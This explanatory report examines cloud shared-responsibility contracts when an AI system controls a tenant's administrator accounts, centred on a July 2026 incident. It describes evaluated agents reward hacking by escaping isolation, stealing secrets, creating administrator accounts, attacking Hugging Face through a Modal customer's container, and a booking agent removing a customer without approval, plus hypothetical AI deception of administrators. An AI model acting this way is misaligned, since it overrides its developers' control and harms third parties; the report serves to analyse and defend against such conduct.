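# Cloud shared responsibility when an AI system controls the customer's administrator accounts

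## What does the shared-responsibility model assume about the customer's administrators?

In cloud computing, a customer organisation, called the tenant, rents computing capacity over a network and runs its accounts and programs on systems that a provider operates. The two divide the work of security under what the industry calls the shared-responsibility model. Broadly, the provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that shares one physical machine among several tenants. The tenant secures whatever it installs and configures, and decides who may issue commands in its account.

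AI laboratories often train and run their models on machines that belong to another company, and some of their staff hold administrator accounts that can start, alter or delete everything the laboratory runs there. The provider treats an order from such an account as the laboratory's own, and cloud contracts generally make the laboratory answerable for it. This works as long as the laboratory's own people control the accounts. It is much less clear what should happen when an AI system is using an administrator's credentials or directing the administrator. This happened in July 2026, when AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools) read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI and gained administrator-level access there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

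### Who secures what

The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) sorts cloud services into three types, each with a different division of responsibility between the provider and the customer.

| Service type | What the tenant rents | What the provider secures | What the tenant secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service (rented machines) | Virtual servers, storage, network equipment | Physical resources, and the isolation of one tenant from another | Operating system, applications, network rules |
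| Platform as a service (managed platforms) | A ready-made environment for its own code | Hardware, operating system, networking, platform software | Application code, service configuration, network access between applications |
| Software as a service (finished software) | Complete applications such as email | Hardware, operating system, networking, the application itself | The settings of the service |

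Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, describes its own responsibility as security "of" the cloud and the customer's as security "in" the cloud. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the customer's responsibility for a rented server starts at the guest operating system, the one inside the rented machine. The customer has to patch that system and set its firewall. With a managed storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, leaving the customer responsible for its data, encryption choices and permissions. A laboratory could easily use all three kinds of service at once, with a training run on rented machines, datasets in managed storage and staff email in ready-made software.

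Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for data, endpoints (the laptops and phones from which people connect), accounts and access management under every type of cloud service. Responsibility for operating systems and applications varies with the service, but the customer is always responsible for its administrators, and so for choosing, checking and removing them. Microsoft has added a further split for AI services, under which it secures the model hosting and the customer is responsible for how it applies the AI. This split suits a company that uses a model hosted by Microsoft, but it is of little use to a laboratory that runs its own model on rented machines, where the ordinary division for infrastructure applies.

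The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2025) tells executives that they cannot outsource the risk to their data, whatever the provider does. It also lists questions for them to ask their security teams, including whether the provider is "willing and able to assist" in an incident. The wording suggests that the customer should find out beforehand. The directorate's companion guidance for small businesses (2025) gives the example of a file deleted either by the customer by accident or by a criminal who has got into the customer's account. The same questions follow in both cases: who keeps the backups, whether the provider sends an alert about an unfamiliar login, and how much help it would give and at what price. Using the same questions for both seems right, because a deletion through the customer's account can look much the same to the provider whoever ordered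 it.

The NSA guidance also states that providers are not responsible for detecting exploitation of cloud resources that results from a customer's mistake. It adds that many providers commit to enter a customer's resources only in specific circumstances, typically to answer a support request, and often with the customer's consent or after notifying the customer. Customers want this restraint because they keep confidential data there, but it also means that the provider does not routinely look at what administrators do inside a customer's systems.

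Many customers misunderstand how the model divides responsibilities. In a 2020 Oracle and KPMG survey, cited in *Understanding the Shared Responsibilities Model in Cloud Services* (Sisodia and Khan, 2022), only 18 percent of respondents said they completely understood their duties for every service type. The figure is old, and a large laboratory's security staff would presumably do better. But even a perfect understanding would not help with a hostile administrator account, because the model treats that account as the customer.

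### The control plane and the account hierarchy

Administrators work through the control plane, the set of interfaces used to create, change and delete machines, networks, storage and permissions. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* contrasts it with the data plane, which does the service's main work, such as running servers and reading and writing stored data. The two are separated for reliability. AWS notes that existing resources remain available even when nobody can create, modify or delete anything. This helps during an outage, but it also means that shutting an intruder out of the control plane does not by itself stop the machines they have already started.

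Access to the control plane has several levels, and the root user has the highest in each AWS account. This user is created with the account and signs in with the email address and password used to open it. It has full access to everything in the account, including billing, and AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* adds that security policies cannot constrain it in some cases. Other providers have comparable owner accounts. A large tenant usually has many accounts, with one management account above a set of member accounts. From the management account, the tenant can remove the member accounts' root credentials or restrict what their root users can do, so the management account's own root user matters most. AWS also warns tenants that the root user's email inbox and phone number are recovery channels, and that no one person should have access to both.

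In their everyday work, administrators create identities for other people and attach policies that list what each identity may do and to which resources. Many of these identities are roles, which have permissions but no permanent password. A person or program that takes on a role receives credentials that expire after a short time.

Programs need identities too. A training job, for example, must prove that it is allowed to read its data from storage, and no human is there to type a password. AWS's *IAM Identities* defines an entity as something that represents either a human user or a "programmatic workload" (IAM, identity and access management, is the AWS service that manages identities and their permissions). AWS recommends keeping human and machine identities distinct, with different permissions for each, but it is up to the tenant to do so. If a tenant gives a machine identity full administrator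 rights, the account has a software administrator, which fits the provider's existing categories.

### One command, from request to execution

When an engineer at a laboratory clicks a button or runs a script to create a server, her computer sends a request to AWS. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, the request includes the action she wants, the resource it concerns, the identity making the request, data about the resource, and details of the circumstances, such as the network address and time.

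IAM then authenticates by matching the credentials against the identities the account trusts. Any password, key or token that passes this match is a valid credential, whoever or whatever is using it.

AWS next checks authorisation, refusing the request unless a policy explicitly allows it. If the organisation has set wider limits over the account, those must allow the request too, and an explicit denial anywhere overrides every permission. The general exception is the root user, whose requests for resources in the account AWS normally allows without a policy granting them. The tenant can also attach conditions, such as accepting a key only from its office network or requiring a second login factor before anyone permanently shuts down a server.

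The control plane then carries out the engineer's command. It finds a physical machine with spare capacity, attaches network connections, prepares a storage volume, generates credentials for the new server and applies the firewall rules. The resulting server may have its own identity.

An administrator's request for a server doesn't include her reason for wanting it. The access conditions come closest, but they cover circumstances such as place, time and login method, and the tenant's administrators wrote them and can usually rewrite them. NSA describes cloud platforms as systems that "do what they're told", with no human oversight on the provider's side. It would be unfair to call this negligence, because a tenant may create and delete machines all day by automated script and is paying for that speed. An order for several hundred servers also looks the same whether it is for a planned training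 run or for something the laboratory's management doesn't know about.

### Four ways to lose an administrator

An administrator is compromised when an AI system is using their credentials or has deceived, pressured or persuaded them. This can happen in at least four ways, which differ in what goes wrong on the tenant's side. In all of them, the provider's two checks return the correct result.

The most familiar way for an AI system to gain control of an administrator account is to steal the administrator's key. AWS's *Secure access keys* opens with the warning that anyone who has a customer's keys has the same level of access as the customer. Theft breaks the assumption that whoever holds a credential is the person or program the customer issued it to. The standard remedy is to revoke the key and issue another, which requires that someone trustworthy still has the rights to revoke it. Temporary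 credentials help because they expire, whereas long-term keys stay valid until someone revokes them.

An AI system that has administrator rights even briefly can create new users and roles, as administrators do every week. No real person owns these new credentials, so nobody will notice strange activity under their own name, and the credentials may keep working after the tenant cancels the stolen key. The shared-responsibility model assumes that the account's list of identities records the tenant's own decisions, and this assumption fails once an intruder can create identities. CyberScoop reported that the agents at OpenAI had obtained a permanent account on one internal service by 4 July 2026. To clean up after such an intrusion, a tenant has to review every identity created since it began, which requires knowing the date.

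In the third case, a laboratory deliberately gives an AI agent administrator rights, perhaps to manage its training machines overnight, and the agent uses them for something the laboratory did not want. Nobody has broken in, since the laboratory issued the credential and chose the permissions. The assumption that fails is that granting a permission amounts to approving each act done under it. This assumption is tolerable with human staff, because an engineer who is technically able to delete every backup knows without a written rule that she should not.

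In May 2026, cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents (Biometric Update, *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats privilege, behaviour and accountability as separate categories of risk. Its summary advises organisations to confine agents to low-risk tasks under strict privilege controls and human oversight. Administering a laboratory's whole cloud account hardly seems low-risk. The agencies also caution that governance built for human actors does not always carry over to autonomous agents (quoted in ITPro, *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*).

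In a real incident in August 2026, an AI assistant asked to book gym classes altered an Australian booking system to reserve them outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Little was at stake and the agent was not a cloud administrator, but the failure was of the same kind, because the assistant completed its task by taking a step its user had not approved.

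In the last case, an AI system deceives a genuine human administrator. It writes her an urgent message that appears to come from her head of security, asking her to widen a role's permissions before an audit that afternoon. She signs in from her own laptop, confirms with her own phone and makes the change. The system could also pressure her into making it, by threatening her or persuading her that a colleague's job depended on it. Either way, the model wrongly assumes that an order from a genuine administrator expresses an informed and free decision by the tenant. Replacing her keys would not help, because no one else has them.

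Quorum approval, which requires several designated people to approve an action separately before it takes effect, is a partial answer. AWS suggests a version for the root user. One group of administrators keeps the password, another keeps the second login factor, and a member of each must be present to sign in. This would probably stop a single deceived person. It would help less if the AI system could write to both groups through the same email and chat. AWS also recommends it for root sign-in, but ordinary administrator roles can do great damage without signing in as root.

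### When the fault lies with the tenant, and when with the provider

All four cases describe a compromised tenant. The provider's own systems are sound, customers remain isolated from one another, and the control plane is executing technically valid commands. When a provider is compromised, the intruder has reached the layer below, such as the software that divides physical machines among tenants or the accounts of the provider's own staff. Other customers on the same equipment may then be at risk, and the provider's logs and assurances become much less reliable. A tenant would struggle to discover this because, as NSA points out, customers usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure and must rely on third-party assessments. A sound provider can help a compromised tenant, but a compromised provider first has to regain control of its own systems.

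The provider's help could matter most in a rogue internal deployment, which is an AI system running on its developer's own or rented computing capacity but outside the developer's control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the nearest public case, in which models under evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. A developer would normally end such a deployment by stopping the machines through the control plane. If the AI system also holds administrator accounts, it can issue commands through the same interface and with the same authority as the security staff, and it may be able to restart what they stop or remove their access altogether. The provider can still switch off the machines because it operates the host systems and the buildings, and its access does not depend on any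 credential the customer issued. A laboratory with its own data centres can send someone to the machine room, but one that rents has to ask the provider to do it.

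## What happened when AI agents gained administrator access in OpenAI's cloud environment?

On Sunday 19 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing obtained administrator rights over part of the company's cloud environment. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert, and later rebuilt the systems the agents had reached. The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI was describing its own failure, but it hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside advisers to validate the key findings.

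### The test environment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a weakness in software and build a working attack on it. OpenAI switches off some of its usual safeguards for such tests to measure the most a model can do. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated space for running programs, with no direct route to the internet. Agents fetched any extra software they needed from Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran inside its research environment. OpenAI deliberately had many of the agents use the same credential for the store.

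The agents also used Artifactory to leave messages for one another, and in late June some of them gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again within about a day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in when the alert came on 19 July.

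OpenAI treats the activity inside its own infrastructure as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. That is fair with respect to cause, since the break-in was over by 19 July. But the two episodes are connected, because some agents on 19 July used key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory.

Artifactory ran on Kubernetes, software that spreads containers over a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a worker node, and a pod is one or more containers that run together. OpenAI used a managed cloud version, in which a provider typically operates the cluster's central software while the tenant decides what runs on the cluster and who may administer it. A cluster administrator can start, change or remove almost anything in the cluster, but doesn't automatically have authority over the rest of the tenant's cloud account.

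### The timeline of 19 July

OpenAI gives its times in UTC, which was seven hours ahead of its San Francisco headquarters. The alert arrived there just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday. OpenAI does not cite the timing as a reason for the delay.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual identity-related requests | – |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets | 2 h 40 min |
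| 15:59 | Agents control a worker node | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:35 | An agent's pod fails to open a copy of a node's disk; a second pod succeeds shortly afterwards | 4 h 32 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:00 | Agents control the connection points through which other agents reach a test challenge | 4 h 57 min |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a test challenge | 5 h 31 min |
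| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account created at 16:48 | 12 h 52 min |

The requests that triggered the alert came from roles associated with Artifactory, and OpenAI only later connected them with ExploitGym. OpenAI writes that it stopped the tests "shortly after investigating the initial alert", but does not state when a person first looked at the alert. The 5 hours 34 minutes therefore include both the investigation and an unknown amount of waiting.

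The secrets came from a cloud-hosted service where OpenAI stored credentials for its systems. They included master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with sensor credentials might be able to interfere with what defenders see, but OpenAI describes no attempt to do so. OpenAI reports that the agents tested what their stolen credentials allowed in the cloud identity service, which controls permissions, but it does not give the results.

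According to the table of events in OpenAI's report, agents had read the 956 secrets 76 minutes before they controlled a worker node. The body of the report, however, describes the node takeover first and presents the agents' spread through the connected environment as a consequence of it. The agents read the secrets using tokens from the files of a compromised worker and cloud credentials that the secrets service accepted, so a good deal of the access came from credentials that already worked.

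In a separate run on the same day, agents based on a different internal model found the leftover key material and used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential for Artifactory. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI notes that these agents did not need to maintain hidden access, because they could create new administrator credentials. Cancelling one of these credentials would have achieved little until OpenAI replaced the key that signed it.

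In two of the most serious steps, agents became administrators of the Kubernetes cluster and used tokens they had collected to create public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud environment. A load balancer distributes incoming traffic among the machines behind it. OpenAI believes the load balancers may have exposed a limited part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet. It does not say when either step happened.

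The load balancers matter for the division of responsibility because the agents created them by sending instructions to a cloud provider's control plane. Most of the agents' other steps took place inside software that OpenAI ran itself.

### What the agents were pursuing

The evidence suggests that the agents were pursuing better test results and nothing more ambitious. OpenAI describes the behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that a model finds a way to earn the reward for a task without doing the task as its developers intended. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join in.

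In a smaller case from training, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a mock social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent gave itself full rights over the machine and used them to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. The task did not require any interest in power, so a provider that waits for signs of such an interest might wait too long.

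OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, to examine agents' transcripts. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they said the agents could already produce an answer to any task before attacking Hugging Face. They said the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for the solutions themselves. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a good score, but METR and Redwood's account implies more deliberate concealment.

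METR and Redwood looked only at 7 to 13 July, so their findings do not cover the day the agents became cluster administrators. The only account of that day is OpenAI's. It fits the same pattern, since the agents went on to take over parts of the test itself and solved a challenge three minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI also found little evidence that the models tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

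### How OpenAI regained control

Responders started containment, which limits what an intruder can do before its access is fully removed, by stopping the tests. They began halting active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 and had completely blocked new ones by 20 July. Early that day, they also shut down six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and closed the known routes to cluster-administrator rights.

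OpenAI then restricted network access. It initially blocked all outbound access from programs in the affected research environment. It also blocked the environment from reaching the Artifactory store, then removed the store from the environment. New controls prevented anyone there from creating internet-facing load balancers. This last measure shows that OpenAI still had the authority to restrict the environment where the agents had been acting as administrators.

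OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the worker nodes it knew to be compromised, and started a full rebuild of the cluster, the managed Kubernetes environment, the relational database and the storage, rather than repairing the cluster piece by piece. This was probably the right choice despite the expense. OpenAI had already rebuilt Artifactory once that month, and agents had found a new way through it within two days. Administrators can leave accounts, keys and altered settings in many places, and it is hard to be sure of finding them all.

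OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the tests. By 23 July its teams reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of internal research models and locked down the weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the Hugging Face attack and any models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the family that had been running with little traffic.

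That last discovery came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI had full control of its accounts and strongly wanted to find every copy. A cloud provider would presumably find the job harder, because it would have to work out which of a tenant's machines were running the model. OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It says the incident affected neither customer data nor the availability of its products.

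### What is public about OpenAI's cloud provider

OpenAI does not name the provider of the cloud environment that the agents entered or describe any action by that provider. It lists the outside parties that took part in the response, including CrowdStrike, lawyers, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog, but lists none of them as a cloud provider.

This silence about the provider's role is hard to interpret. The provider may have noticed nothing, or it may have noticed something and called OpenAI, or helped with the rebuild in ways that OpenAI saw no reason to publish. A tenant can rebuild a cluster with its own commands, so we can't tell from the rebuild whether the provider helped. OpenAI does business with several infrastructure companies, and guessing from technical details which one was involved wouldn't tell us what it did.

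California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, has not settled what happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities and up to a hundred unidentified parties as defendants. The state alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and says the company has otherwise provided little information. The state has yet to prove these claims, and neither news account mentions a cloud provider.

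The litigation may still reveal what part, if any, the provider played. Until then, the events of 19 July are good evidence of what agents did with a tenant's credentials, but very weak evidence of how a provider behaves when this happens.

### Modal and its customer's open door

Modal, a New York cloud company that rents out computing capacity for AI work, did speak publicly about the earlier Hugging Face attack. One of its customers was running an application there that executed code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. The agents used this application as a base to reach Hugging Face.

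According to OpenAI, agents first ran their own code in the customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July. By that evening they had a lasting session with full control inside its container. Late on 12 July they connected the container to Hugging Face's private company network. By then they had been using the customer's rented space for the attack for more than three and a half days.

Modal answered that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents' code had run inside the customer's own container, within the normal boundary between customers, and no other customer's workloads were affected. Modal added that customers can open such a container to the public without a login, but this is never the default. It recommended that customers require authentication, accept connections only from approved addresses, restrict outbound traffic and treat any code users submit as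 untrusted.

Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, gave the same explanation to Nolan for *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026). OpenAI had records from the agents themselves, and its reconstruction also places the activity inside the customer's container. This supports Modal's explanation, and there seems to be no good reason to doubt it.

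Responsibility was divided almost exactly as the shared-responsibility model describes. The provider is responsible for isolating customers from one another, and that isolation held. The customer was responsible for the unsecured access point and for the controls that would have secured it. Other customers can learn from Modal's note which settings to check and that this customer's mistakes did not put their own data at risk.

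Hugging Face was neither the provider nor the tenant, and the shared responsibility model does not assign anyone a duty towards a company under attack from a tenant's rented machine. Hugging Face would have wanted to know whether Modal noticed the traffic, whether it contacted its customer and who finally closed the application. Modal does not say in its note, and did not need to in order to show that it had met its own responsibilities. The same omission would be far more serious if the tenant were a laboratory that had lost control of its account, because outsiders might then depend on the provider to act.

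Agents also used an account at a second outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 9 July they found a customer's leaked credentials in a public archive, and until 13 July they used the account to store files and stolen credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence of harm to the service beyond the use of that account. This episode is closer to the problem of valid credentials than the Modal episode, because the agents logged in with a customer's valid credentials, while the application at Modal required none.

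### The AWS intrusion of November 2025

In an earlier case, an outsider used AI to help gain administrator access to an organisation's AWS account. Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, observed the intrusion on 28 November 2025. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, report that the attacker began with valid test credentials, which the organisation had left in storage that anyone could read. Within eight minutes the attacker had obtained new keys for a user with administrator rights.

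The attacker then spread across 19 identities in the account, by Sysdig's count. Fourteen were sessions under six roles, and five were user accounts. Four of the users already existed, and the attacker issued new keys for them. The fifth was a new user with full administrator permissions. By then, cancelling the credentials the attacker first used would have left them with many others.

With this access the attacker collected stored secrets, logs, source code and internal data, and ran commercial AI models at the victim's expense. The attacker also tried five times to rent a very powerful server for AI work. AWS refused each time because it had no capacity available, and would apparently have supplied the server if one had been free. The attacker then rented a smaller machine at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark could not establish why.

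It is less certain how much of the work a language model did than how fast the attack was. Brucato and Clark infer that the attacker used one from the speed at which the code was written, its style, and mistakes typical of language models, such as requests aimed at made-up account numbers and a reference to a code library that does not exist. Together these signs are fairly persuasive, but the researchers wrote only that they "suggest" a language model was used. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* reported it as fact. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such intrusions and promotes them in the researchers' article.

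AWS said its services had operated as designed, which is correct under the shared responsibility model. The tenant had exposed the credentials and given one of its automated functions more permissions than it needed. AWS checked each request against the permissions the tenant had set and carried out those that passed. AWS is designed to create a new administrator within seconds for any identity permitted to request one, and legitimate customers rely on this every day.

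Only the AWS intruder held a tenant's administrator rights, but Modal and AWS both addressed whether their own part of the system had failed. A provider can truthfully say that its part did not fail even when an intruder controls everything the tenant has, so these answers don't help much in predicting what either company would do if a tenant asked it to disregard the tenant's own administrators.

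### How far the analogy goes

None of these cases involved an AI system holding a laboratory's whole cloud account against its owners, and they differ from that scenario most clearly in the extent of the access. The OpenAI agents had administrator access to one cluster and credentials for several services around it. Axios describes this as administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, and OpenAI does not report that agents reached the top of its account hierarchy. In the AWS case, the intruder took over a member account but failed to get into the management account above it.

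OpenAI's staff could also still log in, stop the tests, delete accounts and impose new limits, and nothing in OpenAI's description of the events suggests that the agents tried to shut them out. So the cloud provider never had to choose between two sets of administrators giving opposite orders. That choice is the hard part of the problem, and there is still no public example of a provider facing it.

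In the AWS case, a person was probably in charge. The comments in the attacker's code were in Serbian, and the attacker seems to have used language models as a fast assistant. The case is therefore useful for judging speed, but not for judging what an AI system would do on its own. The OpenAI case is better evidence on that point because no person directed the agents to attack the company's infrastructure. The agents at Modal also acted without direction, but they controlled only a single container, not the customer's account.

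At OpenAI, agents trying to pass a test obtained credentials that were not meant for them, created administrator accounts and changed the company's cloud environment. Defenders took more than five hours from the alert to begin stopping them. These agents were not trying to keep control of an account, but the comparison is still relevant because an AI system that wanted to do so would first need to take the same steps.

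OpenAI has not published what the agents' tokens for the cloud identity service permitted, so it is unclear how close the agents came to locking out the company's own administrators. The tokens may have allowed little beyond setting up network equipment, in which case the administrators were never in danger of losing access. If the tokens also allowed changes to other people's permissions, the agents could have begun removing the administrators that afternoon, and OpenAI might have had to ask its cloud provider for help.

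## May a provider override instructions that carry valid credentials?

If the agents at OpenAI had locked out the company's own administrators, its cloud provider would have needed a legal basis for overriding instructions that carried valid credentials. Most standard cloud contracts would probably have supplied one, because providers commonly reserve the right to suspend a customer for security reasons, often immediately. Providers do not promise to use that right, however, and their terms are much less clear about smaller steps, such as holding back a single deletion. Separate laws restrict what a provider may read inside a customer's systems and whom it may tell about what it finds.

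### What the AWS agreement allows

Section 2.1 of the AWS Customer Agreement, dated 1 June (AWS, 2026), makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by outsiders, whether or not the customer authorised it. The exception is activity that AWS causes by breaching the agreement. Section 2.1 determines who bears the consequences of an order, but it doesn't oblige AWS to carry out every order it receives.

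Section 4.1 gives AWS the power to refuse. AWS may suspend the customer's right to use "any portion or all of the Services immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the services or a third party, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could expose AWS or others to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS may also suspend that right for a material breach of the agreement.

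The list does not include danger to the tenant alone. If an AI system used an administrator's key to copy a laboratory's unreleased model from one storage area to another within the same account, the laboratory would treat this as an emergency, but AWS could not point to damage to its own systems or another customer. It would have to argue that a model outside its developer's control endangers third parties, that using a stolen key is fraudulent, or that the laboratory has broken its duty to secure the account. These arguments seem good enough if the key was stolen, but they are weaker if the laboratory gave the agent its permissions, because then there is no impostor.

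AWS must also "reasonably determine" that a condition is met, so a vague suspicion about some orders would not be enough. But it only has to determine that the use could be fraudulent or do harm. A credible call from the laboratory's head of security, backed by unusual activity in the account, would probably meet that standard.

Unlike suspension, which is temporary, termination under section 5.2 ends the contract. AWS must normally give 30 days' notice to terminate without a reason. It may terminate immediately if it has grounds for suspension and the problem either cannot be remedied or remains 30 days after the suspension. It may also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be orders.

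Immediate termination would be dangerous for a laboratory, which could lose a model if it kept the only copy in the account. AWS leaves the customer's content in place for 30 days after an ordinary termination, but it doesn't promise to do so when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. Thirty days is also a short time to remedy an intrusion as serious as OpenAI's.

AWS revises the agreement often. The change list in AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) records four updates between January and June 2026, mostly about which AWS company serves which country. A later version is dated 14 August 2026. ConductAtlas' *AWS may suspend for material breach* (2026) quotes the opening of that version's suspension clause and the condition about material breach, and both passages match the June text.

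### How other providers' terms compare

The security conditions in Google Cloud's terms, as of April 2026, differ from AWS's. Microsoft still had its March 2019 Online Subscription Agreement posted in September 2026. Law Insider's *Suspension for Ongoing Harm Sample Clauses* reproduces a clause from Oracle's subscription agreements, though Oracle may use different wording for rented infrastructure. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer provider that specialises in renting out AI accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models). Its *Acceptable Use Policy* reserves a general right to take "remedial action" over prohibited uses.

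| Provider | Trigger | Notice | Scope | Duty to restore | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Reasonable determination of a security risk to the services or a third party, possible harm to others, possible fraud, or material breach | Immediate suspension on notice | Any part or all of the services | None stated | None for unavailability, lost profits or the value of content; otherwise capped at 12 months' fees for the service |
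| Microsoft | Reasonable need to prevent unauthorised access to customer data, or breach of terms | Before suspension, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act immediately | Minimum necessary part | Suspension lasts only while the need exists | Direct damages only, capped at 12 months' payments for the service |
| Google Cloud | Suspected unauthorised third-party access, or reasonable belief that suspension is needed to protect the services or other customers | None required first; reasons on request | All or part of the customer's use | Google lifts it once the circumstances are resolved | No indirect losses or lost profits; otherwise capped at 12 months' fees |
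| Oracle, as reproduced by Law Insider | Belief in a significant threat to the services or to any content, data or applications in them | In advance when reasonably practicable and lawful | Access to or use of the services | Reasonable efforts to restore promptly | Not set in the suspension clause |
| CoreWeave | Content or uses covered by its acceptable use policy | Not established | "Remedial action" | Not established | Not established |

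Google has the lowest threshold of proof, because a suspicion of unauthorised access is enough, but the access must be by a third party. An outside attacker with a stolen key would qualify, but a laboratory's own model is hard to describe as a third party to the laboratory. Against such a model, Google would have to rely on the need to protect its services or other customers, which it might struggle to show while the model stayed inside the account.

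Microsoft's condition fits a compromised tenant better, since it protects the customer's own data and doesn't require a third party. But the access must be unauthorised, which is disputable if the laboratory granted the permissions itself. Oracle's wording is the broadest on this point, because a significant threat to any data or application in its cloud is enough, whoever caused it.

These terms are hardest to apply when an administrator has been deceived. If an employee widens a role's permissions because she believes a forged message, her access is authorised and she is not an outsider. AWS might call the result fraudulent, and Microsoft might say that whatever later uses the role has no authority to read the data. Either argument could succeed, but a provider's lawyers would probably want the laboratory's management to confirm that it had not wanted the change.

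The legal position is simpler once an AI system attacks someone outside the account. The acceptable use policy in Microsoft's *For Online Services* forbids attempts to gain unauthorised access to any account or network, and Microsoft may suspend for a violation "only to the extent reasonably necessary". Google ordinarily gives the customer 24 hours to correct a violation of its policy, but can suspend sooner if one of its grounds for immediate action applies. A 24-hour wait would be far too long for an intrusion as fast as the one Sysdig observed.

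Google's terms have changed since April. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the June and September versions and found changes to billing, termination and payment-related suspension, but none to suspension for security reasons. Google may now terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach cannot be cured.

The terms on restoring service would matter greatly to a laboratory suspended by mistake. AWS sets no deadline or standard for restoration, though presumably it could continue a suspension only while the ground for it lasted. Google promises to lift an immediate suspension once the circumstances that led to it are resolved, but does not say who decides whether they are. Oracle makes that decision itself. Microsoft may terminate the subscription and delete the customer's data if the customer has not fully addressed the reasons for the suspension within 60 days.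 It may also terminate after more than two suspensions in twelve months, so a laboratory that suffered repeated intrusions could lose its service even if it cleaned up after each one.

### What large AI customers have agreed

Standard terms are only a rough guide to an AI laboratory's position, because the largest customers often negotiate their own terms. Google Cloud states that its online terms do not apply to customers that have signed an offline version for the same services. The negotiated contracts between the leading laboratories and the largest cloud companies are mostly private.

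Some terms become public through filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies must file certain important contracts, but may omit details that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential. CoreWeave has filed a redacted copy of its master agreement with Meta. The agreement defines reserved instances as the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of computing capacity. Exclusive use could make a security suspension harder to justify on standard grounds, because a tenant with machines to itself poses less risk to other customers.

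In another filed agreement, CoreWeave makes the customer responsible for compliance by its users and representatives. Law Insider's *Common use of Account Usage Clause in Contracts* quotes two CoreWeave master agreements that make the customer solely responsible for activity on its account, whether the customer or an end user undertakes it. The quoted wording does not mention intruders, but CoreWeave makes customers on its trial programme answerable for all activity "whether authorized or unauthorized", and its acceptable use policy has a similar rule. A customer with a negotiated contract might therefore argue that it is not responsible for an intruder's acts, although this would be hard to win because "activity on its account" is broad.

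None of this establishes when CoreWeave may suspend Meta's service, how much notice it must give, or when it must restore service. CoreWeave's standard *Terms of Service* (2022) would not settle these questions either, because a negotiated agreement can replace them. CoreWeave probably still has some right to suspend, since few providers would agree to keep running a customer's machines whatever they were doing.

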